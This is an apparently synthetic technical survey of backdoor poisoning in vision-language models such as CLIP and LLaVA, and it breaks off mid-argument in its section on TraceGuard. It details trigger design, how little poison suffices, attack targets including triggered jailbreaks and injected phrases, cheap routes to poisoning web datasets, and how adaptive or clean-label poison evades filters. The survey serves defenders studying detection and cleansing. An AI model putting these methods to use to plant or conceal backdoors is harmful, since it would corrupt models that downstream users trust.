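# Defending vision-language models against backdoor poisoning: detection, data cleansing and awareness

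## How a backdoor gets into a model that connects images and text

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that handles images and text together. Some of these models score how well a caption fits a picture, which makes them useful for image search and for sorting photographs into categories. Others describe a picture or answer questions about it. Both kinds learn from large collections of images paired with text, much of it copied from the web. The collections are so large that nobody reads them through before training.

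A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern in the image, a word or phrase in the text, or a combination of the two. The attacker usually plants it by adding poisoned examples to the training data. These examples pair images with captions, or with questions and answers, and train the model to connect the trigger with a target, which is the label, phrase or behaviour the attacker wants. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

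### Two kinds of model

The best-known contrastive model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length, and training moves the embeddings of matching images and texts close together. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, for a batch of $N$ pairs as

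$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

Here $I_j$ and $T_j$ are the embeddings of the $j$-th image and its caption, scaled to length one, and $\langle I_j,T_k\rangle$ is their similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The temperature $\tau$, which the model learns, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Each fraction in the first sum compares an image's similarity to its own caption with its similarity to every caption in the batch, and can be read as the probability of picking the right caption for that image. The second sum does the same for each caption, comparing it with every image. If the model could not tell matching pairs from mismatched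 ones at all, every fraction would be $1/N$, and the loss for a batch of 1,024 pairs would be $\ln 1024$, about 6.9. The loss falls towards zero as matching pairs draw together and mismatched ones move apart. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), OpenAI adopted this formula from work by Zhang and colleagues on learning from paired images and text.

To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes one caption per category ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. Most experiments on backdoors in CLIP use it to measure the backdoor's effect.

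The loss does not depend on whether a caption is true. When a street scene containing the trigger is paired with a caption about bananas, training pulls their embeddings together as it would for any other pair. After enough such pairs, the trigger alone determines where an image is embedded. Bansal and colleagues measured the effect by adding a trigger to 500 photographs and comparing each with its original, on a scale where identical embeddings are at distance 0 and opposite ones at 4. The average distance was 0.4 in a model trained on clean data and 1.62 in the poisoned model, where the triggered photographs formed their own cluster regardless of what they showed.

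A generative vision-language model produces text instead of a similarity score. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on such models, sets out the usual design, which has three components. A vision encoder $E_v$ turns the image $I$ into features $v=E_v(I)$. A projector $P_\phi$, which some papers call an adapter or connector, converts these into inputs $z=P_\phi(v)$ that fit the language model. The language model then combines $z$ with the user's instruction $x$ and writes its output $y$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

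$$p(y\mid x,I)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,I)$$

A vision-language model generates each token based on the image, the instruction and the text so far. Developers teach it to follow instructions by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, each with an image, an instruction and a response. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the responses in this set, so a false response in a poisoned example shapes the model just as a true one would.

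### The backdoor condition, and one example worked through

Write $q$ for a clean input, an image with any text that accompanies it, and $q\oplus t$ for the same input with the trigger $t$ added. Let $r(q)$ be the proper response to $q$, and $r^{*}$ the target. A backdoored model $f$ then satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}f(q)&\approx r(q)\\ f(q\oplus t)&\approx r^{*}\end{aligned}$$

The upper line concerns clean performance, which is how well the model does its ordinary task on inputs without a trigger. Researchers measure it by classification accuracy or by scoring the quality of captions and answers. The lower line concerns the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. *CBV* (2026) lists two objectives for the attacker, to produce the target output reliably and to keep clean performance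 unchanged, since a visible loss of quality might lead users to suspect the model.

A backdoor need not have one fixed target output. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor that lets the attacker choose the target caption after training, including captions with meanings that never occurred in the poisoned data. Any defence that searches for a single recurring output would have trouble with it.

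An early captioning experiment, *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack Against Image Captioning* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), shows how a backdoor usually gets into a model. The target sentence was "you are under attack". A training photograph might show a dog on a beach, with a caption describing the scene. To poison this pair, an attacker adds faint noise to the photograph as a trigger and replaces the caption with the target sentence. During training, the model learns to describe pictures from thousands of ordinary pairs. It also sees many poisoned pairs, with pictures of different things, and learns to produce the target sentence in response to the noise because that is all these pictures have in common. After training, the model describes the cyclist in a new photograph but writes "you are under attack" when the noise is added to it.

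Li and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 94.6% on one collection of photographs and 97.6% on a larger one. Caption quality on clean pictures barely changed by the coarsest measure, but on the smaller collection it fell by 2.4 points by a stricter measure, which counts matching runs of four words. The model also produced the target sentence for 4.9% of clean pictures in the smaller collection and 2.4% in the larger. The attack poisoned 30% of the training data, whereas later attacks on much larger models have succeeded with a small fraction of that.

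### Adversarial examples, targeted poisoning and noise

A backdoor is easy to confuse with an adversarial example, an input subtly altered to make a model get it wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, places adversarial examples at the deployment stage, after training. They exploit weaknesses already present in a model trained without tampering, and cleaning the training data does not remove them. A backdoor exists only because someone tampered with how the model was made. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data, to plant the association, and the test input, to trigger it.

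Targeted poisoning also corrupts the training data, but it has no trigger, so a defender who searches for triggers will not find it. The attacker picks one input in advance and poisons the data so that the model gets that input wrong. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) tests both attacks on CLIP models trained on 3 million captioned images. Three poisoned pairs were enough to give one chosen photograph a chosen wrong label 40% of the time. A backdoor needed about 300 pairs to reach an ASR of 50%, but it worked on any photograph with the trigger on it.

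Captions from the web are often wrong or irrelevant, but models trained on them still work. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that large networks tolerate a lot of random label noise, while a minuscule amount of adversarial noise is enough to cause mistakes that an attacker chooses. This is probably because random mistakes affect the model in different ways and largely cancel out, whereas poisoned pairs all tie the same trigger to the same target.

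This makes poison hard to find in a web-scale dataset, where a poisoned pair may look like one more bad caption among millions. In clean-label poison, the caption may not look bad at all, because it plausibly describes the image. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a clean-label attack on CLIP in which the trigger appears in images whose captions already mention the target, so the attacker doesn't have to change the captions. Bansal and colleagues found that 1,500 such pairs among 3 million gave an ASR of 83.6%, somewhat lower than the more than 99% they got from the same number of pairs with false captions.

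### How little poison it takes

In the same paper, Bansal and colleagues trained the contrastive model CLIP on 3 million pairs, 75 of them poisoned (0.0025%), and the resulting model assigned the target label to 95% of triggered images. The attack success rate (ASR) rose to 98% with 300 poisoned pairs and 99.9% with 1,500. Carlini and Terzis had needed 300 pairs on the same dataset to reach 50%. Because the two groups used different batch sizes and training lengths, among other differences, the result shows that 75 poisoned pairs can be enough but does not establish a minimum.

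The number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, Carlini and Terzis found that the backdoor's strength, measured by how similar any two triggered images became, hardly changed as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75, the backdoor began to weaken once the dataset passed a million pairs. Bansal and colleagues also found little change with 1,500 poisoned pairs in datasets of 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million. If this holds at larger scales, adding more clean data is a poor defence. Using a larger model did not help either. In Carlini and Terzis's tests, a model with 1 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million learned it every time.

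All of these are small models by current standards. The CLIP models that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch classified only about 19% of ordinary test images correctly. But they also took OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, and fine-tuned it on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The ASR was 94.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 59.6% to 58.4%. Fine-tuning can thus add a backdoor to a strong model that previously had none, and anyone who downloads the altered copy gets the backdoor with it.

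The most systematic evidence for generative models comes from *BackdoorVLM*, published in November 2025. The benchmark runs 12 attacks against two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters, on three datasets of captions, questions and dialogues. It has little support for testing defences. In the main experiments, the fine-tuning set held 20,000 clean examples and about 200 poisoned ones (roughly 1%). The attacks aim at five kinds of target. The table lists these with the ASR (%) on LLaVA-1.5 for two triggers, a single word in the instruction and a small patch somewhere in the image.

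| Target | What the triggered model does | Trigger word, 1% poisoned | Image patch, 1% poisoned | Image patch, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | Declines to answer, in a fixed sentence | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Malicious injection | Answers properly, then adds the attacker's phrase | 100.0 | 0.0 | 98.3 |
| Jailbreak | Goes along with harmful requests | 99.7 | 32.3 | 99.7 |
| Concept substitution | Names one thing as another | 73.0 | 17.1 | 71.7 |
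| Perceptual hijack | Describes a different picture, here the *Mona Lisa* | 98.4 | 0.6 | 65.4 |

The 32.3% for jailbreaks overstates the patch's effect, because that model complied with 26.1% of harmful requests without the patch. At 1% poisoning, the patch had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5 and did little better on Qwen2.5-VL. Triggers spread over the whole image worked better, but their success rates varied. One reached 70% to 97% on LLaVA-1.5, depending on the target, and 30% to 72% on Qwen2.5-VL.

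When the trigger included text, every attack on both models succeeded more than 96% of the time on four of the five targets. On the fifth, concept substitution, success ranged from 18% to 78%. Concept substitution is harder than producing a stock sentence because the false word has to fit into an otherwise sensible answer. In the benchmark's example, someone asks what is stopped at the intersection, and the backdoored model replies that the banana is stopped at a traffic light.

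Four of the attacks combine a text trigger with an image trigger, and the text accounted for nearly all of their effect. For refusals, injections and jailbreaks, the text half alone succeeded at least 98% of the time and the image half alone less than 4%. A defence that examines only the images would therefore miss the half that activates the backdoor. But when training discouraged the model from responding to half a trigger, the success rate of one attack's text half alone fell from 100% to 9% on LLaVA-1.5, while the full combination still worked 99% of the time. Testing suspicious words without the matching image would reveal very little about a backdoor of that kind.

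*BackdoorVLM* also varied which components were trained. At 5% poisoning, training only the vision encoder gave an ASR of 99.8% for refusals, and training only the language model gave 99.6%, so a defender cannot clear the model by checking one component. Clean performance did not reveal the backdoor either. LLaVA-1.5's score on ordinary visual questions fell from 76.7 to about 75.2, and even that small loss may be unrelated to the poison, because the comparison is with the model before any fine-tuning.

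Other work on generative models suggests that image triggers need much more poisoned data. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) poisoned half of the training data in its main experiments. When it lowered the rate to 0.1%, three standard image-trigger attacks on a LLaVA model failed completely. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) poisoned 10% by default, and more when an attack was too weak to be worth defending against. These percentages exaggerate the contrast with CLIP because fine-tuning sets are small. In *BackdoorVLM*, 1% means 200 examples, the same order of magnitude as the 75 to 300 pairs that sufficed for CLIP. Still, the claim that a tiny fraction of poisoned data is enough rests on contrastive models and text triggers, and does not carry over to a small patch in a generative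 model's training images.

### Why web data is open to poisoning

All these experiments assume that the attacker can get poisoned pairs into the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether that is realistic. Many large image-text datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user has to download the images. By then, some of the domain names on the list have expired, and whoever buys an expired name controls what its addresses deliver. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023, $60 would have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

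The buyer can change the images but not the captions, which stay fixed in the list. In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the chosen wrong label in 60% of cases. This was targeted poisoning, not a backdoor, but it shows that tampering with images alone can work in a dataset of hundreds of millions of pairs.

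They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this in LAION-400M and in the smaller set of 3 million, and found none. They propose that the publisher include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Several of the affected datasets adopted hashes, but three released after the first version of the paper did not. A strict hash check would discard well over 100 million of LAION-400M's images, which had changed within about a year of its release, apparently for innocent reasons. Hashes also can't help if an image was poisoned before the list existed.

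More recent work still treats poisoning as a threat. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a method for filtering out poisoned pairs, cites attacks on web-hosted datasets as a practical route for introducing them. *CBV* assumes a simpler route, in which the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset on a public repository and waits for people to train on it.

### Where a defender can act

A defender's options depend on when they get involved. A company that collects its own data can examine every image-caption pair, while one that downloads a finished model may never see the data. Before training, filters such as *TraceGuard* look for suspect pairs. During training, RoCLIP, an earlier method discussed in *TraceGuard*, changes which captions go with which images. After training, a defender can try to repair the model, as *CleanCLIP* does by fine-tuning on clean pairs, or monitor the inputs it receives.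 The defender normally doesn't know the trigger or the target at any of these stages.

| Point | What the defender has in hand | What the defender can try | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The pairs, and perhaps another model to score them with | Remove or repair suspect pairs | *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*; *TraceGuard* |
| Training | The pairs, the training procedure and a view of the model as it learns | Keep the trigger and the target from becoming linked | RoCLIP |
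| Finished model | The model's parameters and often a small clean dataset, but seldom the original data | Test for a backdoor, or remove it | *CleanCLIP*; *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* |
| Use | Each input as it arrives, the output, and sometimes the model's internal activity | Reject the input or neutralise the trigger | *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* |

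## Filtering out pairs that mismatch or stand apart

A defender who holds the training data can try to remove the poisoned pairs before training a model on the rest. The defender doesn't know the trigger or the target, so filters rely on other signs of poisoning. Some look for pairs whose text doesn't fit the image, as happens when an attacker replaces the original caption with one about the target. Others look for images that lie in an unusually sparse part of a contrastive model's embedding space. Both signs also occur in ordinary web data, so these filters remove harmless pairs along with the poisoned ones.

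### Noisy pairs and poisoned pairs

*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes accidental labelling errors from poisoned pairs in a dataset of labelled images. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a noisy pair $(x,y')$ contains the unaltered image and a wrong label $y'$ assigned by a person or a program. In a poisoned pair $(g(x),y_t)$, the attacker has used a function $g$ to add a trigger to the image and has replaced the label with the target $y_t$.

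An accidentally mislabeled pair and a poisoned pair might both show a cat with the label "dog", so the label alone doesn't distinguish them. The poisoned pairs differ from accidental errors because they all share a trigger and a target. In a clean-label poisoned pair $(g(x),y)$, the label is correct.

Repetition can also arise by accident. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* examined CC3M, a widely used collection of about 3 million captioned web images, and found 798 similar pictures with an identical caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. There is no sign that anyone planted them, but they had created a backdoor. The researchers used optimisation to recover a cake-like pattern from a model trained on CC3M. When they added the pattern to test photographs, the model matched 92% of them to the cake caption. The figure was 99% for a public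 model trained on a larger, related collection. As a check, they ran the same procedure twice with great white sharks as the target, and the rates were only 45% and 13%. Removing the cake pictures would be sensible even if no attacker was involved.

### Scoring how well the text fits the image

The simplest mismatch filter uses a pretrained CLIP model to measure the similarity $\langle I,T\rangle$ between each image and its caption. The defender discards every pair whose similarity, called the CLIP score, is below a threshold.

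*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) tried this against targeted poisoning that made searches for sheep return pictures of aeroplanes. Clean pairs had scores centred near 0.25 and poisoned pairs near 0.15, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.20. They suggest that a defender who doesn't know which pairs are poisoned can choose a threshold by labelling a small random sample by hand. In the poisoned model's results for sheep, the first aeroplane appeared at about position 2 on average. After filtering and retraining, it appeared at about position 49, close to the 51 of a model trained on clean data, and ordinary searches worked almost as well as before.

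The scoring model must not have learned the poison, because training on a poisoned pair raises its similarity score, and the filter relies on that score being low. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), which proposes SafeCLIP, a safer way of training CLIP, found that similarity no longer separated poisoned pairs from clean ones after a single pass through the data. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) applied the filter while training CLIP from scratch and found it highly ineffective. A defender therefore needs a scoring model trained elsewhere, and has to trust that its training data did not contain the same poison.

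Clean and poisoned scores also overlap. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the CLIP score against nine attacks on CC3M, with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned pair looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, averaged 96%, where guessing would give 50%. But catching every poisoned pair would have meant discarding 46% of the clean ones. Even against a plain patch trigger, where the AUC was 99.6%, it would have meant discarding 34%. Presumably a few poisoned captions happen to match their new pictures, so their scores fall in the middle of the clean ones.

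### Asking a model about the picture

VDC, short for Versatile Data Cleanser, replaces the similarity score with a set of questions. First, a language model (GPT-3.5 in the experiments) writes questions about the label, along with the answers to expect if the label is right. For the label "airplane", one question is whether the object in the image is designed for flying. VDC adds general questions from a list of templates, such as a request for a brief description. Next, a multimodal model called InstructBLIP answers every question by looking at the image. Finally, VDC checks the answers against the expected ones, using simple word matching for yes-or-no questions and the language model for descriptions. The score of pair $i$ is the share of its $N_q$ answers that agree with the label:

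$$s_i=\frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{j=1}^{N_q}\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } j \text{ agrees with the label}]$$

VDC removes the pair if $s_i<0.5$. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a cat and labels it "airplane". If one of six answers agrees with the label by accident, the score is $1/6\approx0.17$ and VDC removes the pair. A pair with three agreeing answers scores exactly 0.5, so VDC keeps it. The kind of trigger makes little difference because the multimodal model still recognizes the cat.

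Zhu and colleagues first tested VDC on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories, with 9% of the images poisoned. Across six attacks, its recall (the share of poisoned items it caught) was 99.9%, and its false-positive rate (the share of clean items it wrongly flagged) was 2.75%. On larger photographs in 100 categories, recall was again 99.9% and the false-positive rate was 1.55%. The false-positive rate was the same for every attack because VDC scores each pair independently of the rest of the dataset. Retraining on the filtered CIFAR-10 data reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 98% to 1.6%. VDC also caught about 99% of noisy labels when 40% of the labels were wrong. This is useful to a defender who wants accurate data, but it makes a flag from VDC weak evidence that anyone has attacked the dataset.

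These experiments used fixed labels, so the language model had to write only one set of questions per category. Free-form captions need a new set for each pair, and asking six questions about each of 3 million images would take 18 million calls to the multimodal model. Captions are also harder to judge than labels. When *TraceGuard* applied VDC to 100,000 captioned web images, VDC flagged about 31% of the clean pairs. Multimodal models have improved greatly since 2023, which should reduce such errors, but even with a better model, VDC would miss poisoned pairs whose captions match their images.

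### Looking for images that stand apart

Isolation filters look for images whose embeddings lie far from those of other images, without checking whether the caption is right. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data in the usual way, then compares each image's embedding with those of a random batch of 2,048 pairs. Unlike the CLIP score, this method needs a model that has learned the backdoor, because only such a model places the triggered images in a separate region. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a batch of this size contains on average 0.2 poisoned images, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours are almost always clean images some distance away.

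The simplest measure is $d_k(q)$, the distance from an image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k=16$ by default. Some clean regions are naturally sparse, however, so a large distance can be normal there. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by comparing the distance with the same measure for each of the image's neighbours, $N_k(q)$:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

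A value near 1 means the image has about as much space around it as its neighbours do, and a higher value means it is more isolated than they are.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of nearby points grows with distance. If $F(r)$ is the probability that another point lies within distance $r$, then

$$\mathrm{LID}=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

When points lie evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the distance quadruples the number of points within it. $F(r)$ is then proportional to $r^2$, and the formula gives an LID of 2. The researchers estimated each image's LID from the distances to its neighbours and tried treating high values as suspicious.

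Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) uses LID to correct SLOF:

$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}$$

The exponent reflects how distance relates to density. If the distance to an image's $k$-th nearest neighbour triples, the points around it are 3 times sparser along a line but 9 times sparser on a sheet. SLOF in effect treats the points as lying along a line everywhere.

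With $k=3$, an image might be at distance 0.9 from its third neighbour, while its three neighbours are at distances 0.3, 0.3 and 0.45 from their own third neighbours. The ratios are 3, 3 and 2, and SLOF is their mean, $8/3\approx2.7$. If the neighbours have a dimensionality of 2, DAO squares the ratios before averaging them, which gives $(9+9+4)/3\approx7.3$. If all four distances were 0.3, both scores would be 1.

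The researchers could download 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs and poisoned between 0.01% and 0.1% of them, depending on the attack. The table gives the AUC (%) for selected attacks. The image encoder is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, in the first three results columns and a vision transformer, a newer design, in the last.

| Poison | SLOF | DAO | LID | SLOF, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
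| Patch trigger | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 96.4 |
| Patch trigger, clean-label | 97.1 | 97.1 | 88.2 | 71.5 |
| Colour filter as trigger | 99.6 | 99.6 | 61.1 | 97.7 |
| Faint overlaid picture as trigger | 99.9 | 99.9 | 54.9 | 88.4 |
| Three triggers with different targets | 98.7 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 86.2 |
| Targeted poisoning, no trigger | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 98.5 |

SLOF and DAO perform almost equally well, so DAO's correction for dimensionality adds little here. Both work better with ResNet-50 than with the transformer. LID by itself is unreliable. The researchers suggest filtering the data with ResNet-50 and then training any model on the cleaned data.

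Because poison is so rare, even a detector with an excellent AUC discards far more clean pairs than poisoned ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the 2.3 million pairs include about 230 with the patch trigger. When SLOF catches 95% of them, it also wrongly flags 0.25% of the clean pairs, about 5,750, or 26 for each poisoned pair caught. For the clean-label attack, it wrongly flags 11% of the clean pairs, or roughly 258,000.

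The researchers removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained the model from scratch. The ASR fell from 100% to zero for the patch attack and from 95% to zero for its clean-label version, while accuracy on clean images dropped by at most one percentage point. The colour filter attack still worked on 9.6% of images, and the three-trigger attack on 15%.

Detection took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, compared with 4 and 11 hours for two older methods. That excludes the roughly 100 processor-hours needed to train the initial CLIP model, and the defender must then train again on the filtered data. Some filters for generative models similarly need a model already fine-tuned on the suspect data. The results may also depend on the setting. *TraceGuard* reports that the same detector caught only 4.8% of patch-triggered poison in a sample of 100,000 pairs.

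### Using the obvious poison to find the rest

CASCADE, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, uses mismatch to find the most blatant poison and then searches for captions that resemble it. To measure mismatch, it takes a small network $G$ from an existing captioning model and uses it to turn the image embedding $I$ into a text embedding $\hat T=G(I)$, which represents a caption that would suit the image. It then compares how well this and the actual caption $T$ match the image, with all embeddings scaled to length one:

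$$\Delta=\left|\langle I,\hat T\rangle-\langle I,T\rangle\right|$$

If the generated text has a similarity of 0.30 to the image, a suitable caption with a similarity of 0.28 gives $\Delta=0.02$, and a poisoned caption with a similarity of 0.12 gives $\Delta=0.18$. The subtraction corrects for images that match every text poorly.

CASCADE models the values of $\Delta$ across the dataset as a mixture of three bell curves. It accepts a pair as clean if the pair belongs to the lowest curve with a probability above 80%. The 100 pairs with the highest $\Delta$ become a reference set of presumed poison. Everything else goes to a second stage, which ignores the images and examines only the captions. For each caption $t$ it computes $A(t)$, which is 1 minus the average similarity between $t$ and the 100 reference captions. It also computes a value $\alpha_i$ for each reference caption by comparing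 it with the other 99 in the same way. These give a conformal p-value:

$$p(t)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge A(t)\}}{101}$$

A low p-value means that the new caption resembles the reference captions, which are presumed to be poisoned, less than almost any of them resembles the others. CASCADE accepts the pair as clean if $p(t)\le\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, this happens when at most four reference captions have a value as high as the new caption's.

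The calibration guarantees that a poisoned pair in the second stage has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of passing as clean. This requires the poisoned caption and the reference captions to be exchangeable, meaning no ordering of them is more likely than any other. The poisoned caption's value is then equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks, so it lands in the top five with probability $5/101$.

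This guarantee doesn't cover poison that the first stage accepted, and it doesn't limit how much clean data CASCADE removes. It is also too loose to rule out a backdoor. At the 0.5% poisoning rate in the experiments, a dataset of 3 million pairs contains 15,000 poisoned ones. If the second stage let through 5% of them, 750 would remain, ten times the 75 that were enough for Bansal and colleagues to plant a backdoor.

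The exchangeability assumption is also doubtful. CASCADE picks the most extreme mismatches as its reference pairs, so they are not a random sample of the poisoned pairs, and Chen and colleagues concede that the assumption holds only approximately. For eight of their nine attacks, they found that 92% to 98% of the reference pairs were poisoned, but they give no figure for the clean-label attack, where mismatch should be least useful. CASCADE would still select 100 presumed poisoned pairs from a dataset that contained no poison.

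CASCADE performed better in experiments than its guarantee alone would suggest. It could catch every poisoned pair while discarding an average of 5.8% of the clean ones, and detection added 12 minutes to training. Filtering reduced the average ASR from 80% to 0.1%. Accuracy on clean images was 58.2% after filtering, compared with 59.7% for a model trained on clean data. Adaptive attacks designed with knowledge of both stages reduced the AUC from 98.7% to as low as 93.9%, and up to 11% of triggered images still produced the target after filtering.

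The size of CASCADE's improvement over its rivals is less certain. For four attacks, the CASCADE paper's false-positive rates for SafeCLIP at 100% recall match, to two decimal places, those that *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports at 95% recall on data with much less poison. For two attacks, the CASCADE paper also reports an AUC for DAO that is below the minimum implied by DAO's false-positive rate in the same paper.

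### Five hard cases

Suppose a website has captioned a photograph of a dog "sunset over the harbour". The CLIP score and VDC would remove this pair, since they don't distinguish innocent mismatches from malicious ones. The local-outlier methods would normally keep it, because they score the position of the image, and photographs of dogs have plenty of neighbours. CASCADE would probably keep it too. The pair might fail the first stage, but it should pass the second because its caption doesn't resemble captions about the attacker's target. CASCADE would remove it only if it were among the 100 worst mismatches in the dataset.

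A correctly captioned photograph of a rare orchid is more of a problem for the local-outlier methods. If the dataset has few similar pictures, the orchid is as isolated as a triggered image and gets the same high score. Mismatch filters instead remove the pair if the scoring model doesn't recognise the subject. VDC had more trouble with fine distinctions, wrongly flagging 4.1% of clean images in a set of ten dog breeds, compared with 1.55% in the 100 more varied categories. For CASCADE, an unfamiliar subject could produce a large $\Delta$, but the second stage should again keep the caption unless it resembles the poison. The small loss of accuracy after filtering doesn't show how much rare material was removed, because losing it would barely change an average over many common categories.

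VDC cannot detect clean-label poison, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, because the label is correct. The CLIP score does little better, with an AUC of 79% in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Local-outlier methods can still find the trigger's effect on the image embeddings, and with ResNet-50 they mostly do. The score with the transformer was only 71.5%, partly because the model had evidently not learned the trigger well, as the attack succeeded on only 19% of images. But on a dataset of about 12 million pairs, where the same attack succeeded 91.5% of the time, SLOF reached only 89.7% even with ResNet-50.

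CASCADE's first stage also performs poorly against clean-label poison, and using it alone left an ASR of 37%. The second stage reduced this to 0.8%, because the poisoned captions all mention the target. Clean captions can mention it too, so if the target is "banana", the second stage may also remove many genuine pictures of bananas unless the first stage has already accepted them. These pictures make up such a small part of the dataset that removing them would barely raise the overall false-positive rate.

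An attacker can also insert a single phrase into an otherwise accurate caption, so that a generative model learns to produce the phrase when the trigger appears. The rest of the caption keeps the CLIP score close to normal. In VDC, five of six answers may still agree with the text, giving a score of 0.83, well above the threshold. The local-outlier methods compare images and don't examine the phrase. On one such attack, *TraceGuard* measured a recall of 7% for the CLIP score, 18% for VDC and 4% for the local-outlier detector. CASCADE would probably accept many of these pairs in its first stage because $\Delta$ stays small, so they would never reach its test for repeated text.

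At high poisoning rates, a poisoned image's nearest neighbours are often poisoned too. At a rate of 10%, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains about 205 poisoned images, so all 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image may be poisoned. The distances in the SLOF formula are then similar and the score approaches 1, as it does for a clean image. The AUC for SLOF fell from 99.9% at a 5% poisoning rate to 63% at 10%. Using 256 neighbours, enough to reach beyond the poisoned cluster, restored it to almost 100%. LID failed at a much lower poisoning rate, ranking nearly every poisoned image as less suspicious than the clean ones once 1% of the data was poisoned.

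VDC avoids this problem by judging each pair separately, and its results on CIFAR-10 were almost the same at poisoning rates of 0.9% and 9%. CASCADE treats repeated captions as evidence of poison, and its AUC stayed between 96.8% and 98.1% when 10% of the data was poisoned. Such rates would be very hard to reach in a web-scale dataset, but an attacker could poison 10% of a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples with only a few hundred. Defenders using local-outlier methods on a small set would therefore do better to start with the larger neighbourhood.

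## Finding poison that looks normal pair by pair

An attacker can make every poisoned pair look ordinary, but a few hundred such pairs can change what a model learns from thousands or millions of clean ones only if they all push it towards the same target. *TraceGuard*, which appeared in September 2026, uses this idea in a filter of the same name. The filter searches the whole dataset for patterns that poisoned pairs share, such as a phrase that turns up beside very different pictures. The defender runs it before training and doesn't need to know the trigger, the target or the poisoning rate.

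### The argument and the gap in it

Attacks can remain effective when each poisoned pair looks plausible. In one study, five such attacks succeeded between 70% and 100% of the time. The CLIP score, which measures the similarity between image and caption, caught at most 13% of the poisoned pairs at a threshold that flagged 5% of the clean ones.

No disguise can remove the effect on training, however, because that effect is the attack. Let $D_c$ be the clean pairs, $D_p$ the poisoned ones, and $J(D)$ a measure of how strongly a model trained on $D$ shows the target behaviour. The attack succeeds if the poison raises $J$ by at least some amount $\kappa$:

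$$\Delta J=J(D_c\cup D_p)-J(D_c)\ge\kappa$$

The next step divides this increase among patterns that several poisoned pairs share. A pattern $z$ may be a trigger, a phrase, or a repeated link between one concept and another. If $Z$ is the set of these patterns and $\epsilon$ the poisoning rate, then

$$\Delta J=R+\epsilon\sum_{z\in Z}C(z)$$

Here $C(z)$ is the estimated contribution of the pairs that carry $z$. It grows with their number and their average effect on training. The remainder $R$ is everything else, including interactions between pairs, effects that no shared pattern explains, and estimation error.

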